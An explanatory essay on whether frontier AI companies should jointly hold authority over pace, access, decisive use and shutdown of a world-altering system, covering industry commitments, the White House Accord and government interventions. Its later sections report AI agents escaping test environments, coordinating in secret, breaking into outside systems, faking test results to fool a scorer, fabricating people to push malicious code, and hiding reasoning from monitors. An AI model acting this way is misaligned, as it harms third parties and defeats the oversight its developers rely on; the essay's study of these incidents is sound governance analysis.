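# Should frontier AI developers jointly hold authority over a world-altering AI system?

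## What would it mean for AI developers to govern a world-altering system together?

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One proposal for governing the technology is that several of these companies should form a developer consortium, a standing arrangement in which they make decisions together and hold one another to them. If a member built a system able to change the world, the consortium would decide how anyone could use it. Whether that is a good idea depends a great deal on which decisions the companies would share and how firmly each would bind itself to the others.

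### The developers and the systems

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. All five, along with the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on safety controls, in September 2026, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Chinese developers also train advanced models, but none signed.

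Any such list soon goes out of date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) set the frontier at training runs larger than any before them, which it put at 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under a definition like this, a company can reach the frontier or fall behind it within a year or two. If a consortium's membership were fixed, a company outside it could one day have a more capable system.

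A world-altering system is an AI system whose use could shift the balance of power between states, or change most people's lives, in ways that are hard to reverse. Writers on the subject more often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Whether a system is world-altering depends on its consequences, so one that is mediocre at most human work could still qualify if it were good enough at one dangerous task.

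Breaking into computers is the nearest example. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum encryption standards, so this case falls short of world-altering. But a developer that could break most of the encryption in use, and told nobody, could read private traffic and impersonate banks or ministries until somebody noticed.

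Such harm might also happen without anyone ordering it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, though Amodei adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

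Automated AI research differs from other uses because it needs no customer and no release. A developer uses its models to build better models, which then do the same job faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that it began driving progress across the industry around the summer of 2026. If the process ran far enough, a company with a slight lead could end up very far ahead. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms become a hundred thousand times more efficient within one year. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would miss most of this, so OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for periodic outside assessments of what developers do with powerful models internally.

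A lead of that size could become a decisive military or economic advantage. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which could help a small group carry out a coup. Rulers have always needed many people to do those jobs, and those people could refuse.

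### Four powers

Discussions of who should control such a system tend to treat four separate powers as one: setting the pace of training, deciding who gets access, ordering or forbidding a decisive use, and shutting the system down.

Most current debate is about the pace of training. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development. Each company now sets its own pace and fears that rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which they said the world does not yet have.

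Controlling access means deciding who may use an existing model: everybody, vetted customers, a single government, or only the company's own staff. Developers make this choice with every release. Anthropic and OpenAI used the same power when they restricted access to their cryptographic findings, consulting closely with the US government about what to disclose and when. The government has also used it against the companies' wishes, or at least ahead of their plans. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

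A decisive use is one that would itself alter the world, such as disabling another country's networks. Companies have no real experience of making decisions about such uses. Bostrom's account of what an AGI company could decide covers which products it develops, who can buy them, at what price and on what conditions. These are large decisions, but they are still business decisions. Ordering an attack is the kind of decision that constitutions reserve for governments, and forbidding one's own government to attack is hardly less political.

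Shutdown may need the most engineering, even though it sounds simplest. Somebody must be able to cut power to the data centres or lock up the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. Bostrom mentions remote mechanisms that would disable critical hardware once enough key-holders agreed. This is a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs the approval of at least k of n key-holders. If k is 1, a mistaken or hostile key-holder can stop the system alone, but requiring unanimous approval lets any single key-holder keep a dangerous system running.

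One body does not have to hold all four powers. Forethought's design for an AGI project under several democratic states shows how a treaty might divide them. The project would have nine founding states, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Major decisions, including deployment, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block any of them but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take at least six of the nine. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take the system for itself.

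OpenAI's blueprint also divides the powers, though less visibly. It says democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI innovation. But the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could only evaluate models and recommend safeguards. It could not block a release, and developers would still decide whether to deploy. The proposal's "democratic governance" therefore does not cover all four powers.

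### From exchanging information to a merged project

Companies can also cooperate more or less closely. Suppose one developer's model learns to defeat most computer defences, and the developer wants to lend it to its own government's intelligence service. The other developers' say in that decision depends on the form of cooperation the companies have agreed on.

The weakest form of cooperation is exchanging safety information, such as threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Several developers already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers for legal certainty so that developers can share more. In the example, the developer would tell its rivals what the model can do and how it found out, but it would still decide alone who could use the model.

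Common standards require more of each member, because all of them must follow the same procedures. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body to set such standards. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. The planned authority would have no government oversight at first, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Standards might require the developer in the example to test its model and bring in outside evaluators. If the model passed, the loan could go ahead.

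Under a joint pause agreement, members promise to stop training more capable models for a time or, in the milder version now under discussion, to train them no faster than an agreed rate. Such a promise is of little use unless rivals can check it. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the arrangement, including office badges and company laptops. A pause would stop the developer in the example from training a stronger successor but would not affect the model it already has.

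Under a shared veto over uses, the developer must ask the other members, who may refuse. The group might require unanimity, which gives every member a veto, or adopt a k-of-n rule, under which approval from k of the n members is enough. No group of frontier developers has announced an arrangement like this. The joint statement on cryptography contains no mention of a right for either company to overrule the other, though it can look like such an arrangement because two fierce competitors held back dangerous findings at the same time and in the same words.

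The closest form of joint governance is a merged project, in which the companies pool their staff, chips and models under one board. Bostrom describes a version in which a single "AGI Corp" buys up its competitors and the US government agrees to waive antitrust enforcement, but he takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. The board of a merged project could refuse the loan, and it could also order the loan over the objections of the engineers who built the model.

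Joint authority is the power of the consortium as a whole, rather than any single member, to permit, forbid or order a use of the system. On this scale, it begins at the shared veto. The companies are governing together when a member that disagrees about a particular use must obey the group's decision. If that member can hear the others out and then do as it planned, they are only cooperating. A binding pause agreement comes close to joint authority because it constrains unwilling members, but it restricts the development of systems and leaves open what their owners do with them. A standards body could later gain joint authority if it acquired the power to forbid particular uses.

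Even a merged project would bind only its own members. Forethought's plan relies on governments to outlaw frontier training elsewhere, which a group of companies cannot do. If the group slowed down, an outsider could overtake it. Amodei concedes that this risk limits pacing, which in democracies can last only as long as American companies keep their lead over Chinese ones.

### The arguments and the other candidates

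Two arguments favour giving developers this authority. The first is their knowledge. The companies' own researchers found the cryptographic weaknesses, in models that nobody outside the companies had, and the companies reported them to the government. The second is speed, since AI may move faster than any legislature. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

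There are four objections to giving the companies joint authority. First, they have no public mandate, so they may lack legitimacy, meaning the right, and not just the ability, to decide for others. OpenAI's own blueprint gives democratic governments the final word on rules and safeguards. Second, the companies have enormous commercial interests in the outcome. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Third, antitrust law, which exists to keep competitors from making decisions together, may forbid much of what a consortium would do. Fourth, each company answers to a host government, the state where it has its headquarters, staff or main data centres, and that government may take the decision away from it.

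None of this settles the matter, because somebody will hold these powers and every candidate has faults. If the developers do nothing together, the authority may fall to whichever firm builds the system first. It could also fall to one state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, now before Congress or in draft, that would leave development to the companies but let the government block dangerous models. A group of states could hold the authority under a treaty like Forethought's. An international body such as the United Nations could also hold it, with a broader claim to speak for everyone but, in Forethought's view, a much smaller chance of getting started. Forethought compares its plan with a US government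 project, regulated private enterprise and a UN-led project, but its main alternatives do not include a consortium of companies with authority of its own.

The last candidate is the public, which could exercise the authority through elections and legislatures, or more directly. Bostrom would let individuals and governments around the world buy voting shares in the leading AGI company or companies, though he acknowledges that individual people in poorer countries would have very little influence.

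## What have the developers already decided jointly?

Frontier developers have made promises about how they would treat one another since 2018. Until 2026, most of these promises were easy to make because they concerned systems that did not yet exist. The newer ones concern models that companies have already trained, and the US government has been involved in most of these newer promises.

### Promises about future systems

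OpenAI made the earliest promise in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might trigger the promise.

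OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival goes further than most later commitments, since keeping it would come close to merging the two projects. But no other leading developer offered the same, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and near enough to success, to deserve the help. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are close to the frontier and none is clearly ahead.

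In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short note called "Governance of superintelligence". They argued that the leading developers would need some coordination and described two ways to get it. Major governments could set up a project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or the developers could jointly control the pace of development by agreeing to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. The three did not expect companies to police such a limit unaided, so they also wanted an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the largest projects. The note was a proposal and did not commit anyone, including OpenAI, to act on it.

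Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, their first standing joint body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its founders and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

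Some of this sharing has as much to do with business as with safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor extracts a model's answers, against its owner's terms of service, to improve the competitor's own model. The Forum holds none of the four powers, and members that send or receive warnings through it keep control of their own models.

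The broadest of the early promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen companies that signed included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

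The commitments nominally cover both pace and access, but each company writes its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. A company that breaks the commitments faces no penalty. All sixteen companies made the same promise, but none gained the right to hold another to it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they looked for problems that the maker's own tests might have missed, including misalignment, which is behaviour that a model's developers did not want. Letting a competitor publish your models' faults takes some trust, but the companies tested models that were already on the market, so neither gained any influence over the other's releases.

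### Restricted releases

In 2026 the best models became so good at breaking into computers that their developers stopped offering them to everyone. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave participants especially powerful models for defensive work and $10 million in credits for using them. In the spring Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered a new model, Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security companies because of the model's hacking abilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*, within days OpenAI was working on a model that it would also give only to a small group.

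Each company controlled access to its own model. Anthropic's choice of partners placed no obligation on OpenAI, and the two policies became similar without any announced agreement. Such parallel restraint can work well while it lasts, but a third developer with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone.

That summer the government intervened twice, taking part of the decision away from both companies. The Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and the administration approved a limited release two weeks later. That approval came within hours of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to customers the administration had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI complied, though it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".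 So the government can overrule a developer about its own model and make it obey, which no arrangement among the developers had ever done.

In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Companies may in principle decline a review, but the Commerce Department had just shown what a government can do to a company it disagrees with, so the framework may be less voluntary in practice.

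The developers also began to issue joint warnings. On August 27 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter's call for "collective action", by which the signatories meant that organisations should hurry to secure critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water treatment plants. The signatories were advising the likely victims, and were not exercising any of the four powers over the models that would make the attacks cheaper.

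Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would still release the model broadly and soon, and would at first limit only its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The restriction may well have been right, but OpenAI decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and how to respond, which shows how much discretion a company keeps when it polices its own thresholds.

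### The proposals to slow down

Restricting a finished model does not slow the training of the next one. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 raised the issue of slowing training. It is good evidence of what many people inside the companies wanted, but its signatories were employees, who addressed the US government and could not commit their employers to anything.

Amodei's September essay carried more weight because, as a chief executive, he can change what his company does. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.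 His plan for gaining that time has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the others. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

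Only the first step bound anyone, and it required Anthropic to accept inspection but not to slow down. The second step would limit the pace of development, and no company can take it alone. Here the essay returns to an idea from OpenAI's 2023 note, an agreed limit on how fast capabilities grow, but the essay's author now runs a leading competitor and thinks the danger is months away.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call, Axios reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. One would expect such contacts before a joint pause agreement, and they have since drawn an antitrust lawsuit. But they do not amount to an agreement, and a general endorsement of pacing does not set a rate for any particular company. Amodei himself turned to legislation in November.

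### The White House Accord

The developers next acted together at the White House on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman (now OpenAI's president) signed for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Despite its title, the Accord applies to today's frontier models as well as to any future superhuman system, because Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general and ordered federal agencies to use it that same day.

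Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
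- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

Earlier incidents clearly prompted the passage on hacking. Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

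Each of the four layers is part of a single company or reports to one. An auditor who finds a serious fault at Meta reports it to a committee of Meta's board, and nobody has to tell Google or Anthropic. The only collective promise is to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices for safety. On the scale of cooperation, this falls between exchanging information and adopting common standards. No signatory gave up any control over pace, access, decisive uses or shutdown.

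The Accord also carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories did accept that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

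The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, according to the White House, the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met these deadlines, which is an improvement on September, when the commitments had no dates. A company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed and may displease an administration that can make business difficult for it, but the Accord itself sets no penalty.

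### The cryptography findings

The most serious test so far of how developers handle a dangerous capability began that summer. On July 28, Anthropic published two results its researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, so Anthropic described both openly, as cryptographers normally do.

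Other results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They also informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

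Accounts differ on what the government did next. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On December 8 the NSA pushed back against such reports and said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It seems likely that officials asked for some kind of pause, because two news organisations reported such a request, both relying at least partly on private conversations. It is unclear how firmly officials asked. The companies would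 have been free to refuse a request, unless they feared what might follow.

The matter became public in the first week of December. On Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the move in a joint statement the same day. Government agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but this did not reassure investors. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a plunge in cryptocurrencies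 and confusion even among security experts about how bad the news was.

Anthropic and OpenAI then issued their own joint statement on Saturday, December 5, which the White House promptly circulated. They confirmed the weaknesses and announced that they would withhold their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

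The two companies did not announce a pause. They defended the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. At least in this field, then, they publicly argued against the slower pace that the government had reportedly sought. They did restrict access considerably, and in step with each other.

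The same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, said it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (quoted by Caputo and colleagues). The Accord may have helped set the tone, but its four layers concern a company's internal controls, and it leaves each developer to decide what to disclose about a discovery.

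The joint statement is the closest thing in this record to a shared decision about a dangerous capability, but it also shows how far the developers are from joint authority. Each company withheld its own findings. Google, which had reportedly made some of the same progress, joined the broader statement on Wednesday but not the one on Saturday. If Google decided to publish an attack, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have any right under these arrangements to prevent it. Since 2018 the developers have formed a habit of consulting each other, a fairly strong one for companies that compete so hard, but they have created no body that can overrule a member. The Commerce Department was the one that overruled a developer in 2026.

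## Do the developers' knowledge and speed justify giving them the decision?

The developers' best claim to joint authority is that they know their systems better than anyone else does and can act on that knowledge sooner. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only the developers see unreleased models, their training data and the results of internal tests.
2. The capabilities of these models change within weeks.
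3. Legislatures take months or years to act.
4. People who lack current knowledge of a world-altering system, or who get it too late, will decide badly about its use.
5. Therefore whoever is to decide well must be inside the firms.

Most of this is a matter of fact, and 2026 supplied a lot of evidence, some of it awkward for the developers.

### What outsiders can see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, but part of the gap is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone who judged Anthropic's capabilities by its products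 would have underestimated them.

The US government learns about such models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a loan. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for a single cybersecurity programme. IFP estimates that each technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing power. To do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI would need $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. To match the share of its budget that the British government spends on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States would have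 to spend $850 million a year.

CAISI has other troubles besides money. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In July its director resigned after three months in the job, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

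Congress has started on a remedy with a bill to put CAISI into law, which cleared a House committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

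Laws also change more slowly than models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that developers were already updating their models almost weekly. He expected any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of model the first draft had hardly addressed. California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, took only about nine months from introduction to signature in September 2025, though the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

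Even after a law is signed, what it requires may remain unsettled. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology cites this example in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on similarly undefined terms.

So the premises are broadly right, but each of them overstates the case. The shortage of public expertise is real, but it is largely a choice. If a state lost its claim to a power whenever it failed to staff the relevant office, an industry could acquire authority by lobbying against the office's budget. (OpenAI, to its credit, has lobbied for the opposite, and wants CAISI to have permanent funding and the freedom to offer competitive pay.)

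Some outsiders see what the developers see. AISI tests versions of frontier models that customers can't buy, with some safety filters turned off. The developers must consent to this access, and in the United States it has been patchy. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

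A legislature is the slowest part of a state, and agencies can act faster. The Commerce Department took only two weeks to move from banning Anthropic's cybersecurity model to allowing a limited release, whether or not the decision was good. Legislators can also set limits in advance and leave an agency to apply them hour by hour.

### What the developers noticed

The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of any argument that the developers' knowledge justifies giving them the decision. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an internal research model that it never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave one another messages.

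According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent posted the first message to a shared message board on May 12. In late May an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden use of the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team repaired it and, as a side effect, wiped the messages, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

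Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate on July 19. It traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. Before the investigation began, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's staff had first seen the warning signs about eight weeks before the announcement, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

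OpenAI then let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), METR's account of the work, describes three investigators working on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to fake the answers to their test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept the fakes. OpenAI later established that its scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so the attack did not improve their scores.

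The investigation reveals less about OpenAI than about its agents. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered almost nothing outside July 7 to 13, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The evidence that OpenAI reacted slowly therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate it.

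Anthropic's record is similar but milder. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude's unauthorised break-ins began in April and that Anthropic first disclosed them on July 30. The company managed to reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it a real connection.

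A public body also had an incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

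AISI's own precautions also fell short. It deliberately left the internet connection open and did not monitor the test as it ran, so it caught the agent only through general security monitoring. It admits that it was too slow to reassess the risk as models improved. The behaviour began four days after OpenAI publicly described what its own agents had done.

The gap between three days and eight weeks is a poor basis for ranking the two organisations, because AISI was running one modest exercise while OpenAI was training and testing several new models. But the incidents undercut the idea that people inside a firm know what its systems are doing. Ball, who favours a large private role in governing AI, concedes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. The problem may be getting worse, because Mills' sources describe advanced internal models that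 hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

A defender of the developers can reply that the developers still know more than anyone else, and that somebody has to decide. This is a reasonable basis for choosing between two possible decision-makers, but a much weaker reason for letting the better-informed one act, because when neither knows enough, the right decision may be to wait.

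### From knowledge to authority

Suppose the developers did understand their systems thoroughly, and one system could disable another country's military networks. They could estimate how likely the attack was to work, whether it would spread to hospitals, and whether they could call it off halfway. Whether to launch it depends on other things that nobody learns by training a model, such as whether that country is a real threat, how it would retaliate, and whether the people who would suffer the retaliation accept the risk.

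The government has some of the knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's blueprint says the federal government has capabilities that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the commentary on OpenAI's proposals, Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use these capabilities in model testing do not yet exist in usable form. So neither the developers nor the government currently has everything needed for a good decision.

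Ball makes perhaps the best case that some work must stay with the developers. He lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security flaws, hardening models against manipulation, watching for illicit requests and giving the government models to test. These tasks involve making a system safe and reporting on it, not deciding what a very powerful system is for. Ball also proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify developers that volunteer, instead of letting developers govern themselves. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

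Technical questions and questions of value are not always easy to separate. Estimating that a model has a 2 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control is a technical task, and deciding that 2 per cent is acceptable is a value judgement, but the same few people often do both in the same memo. Experts will influence such decisions whoever formally makes them, which is a good reason to have other experts check their work but not to give them the final say as well.

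Outsiders can also acquire the developers' expertise. Three outsiders with access to the transcripts and staff produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour after six days on site. Anthropic has since given METR wider access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, initially for eight weeks, and allows its employees to share confidential information. Amodei compares his plan for embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Even if good decisions require someone inside the firm, then, that person need not be an employee. So far, though, the developers have set the terms of access. OpenAI, for example, chose which week METR and Redwood would study. Public bodies would need a legal right to such access before they could rely on it.

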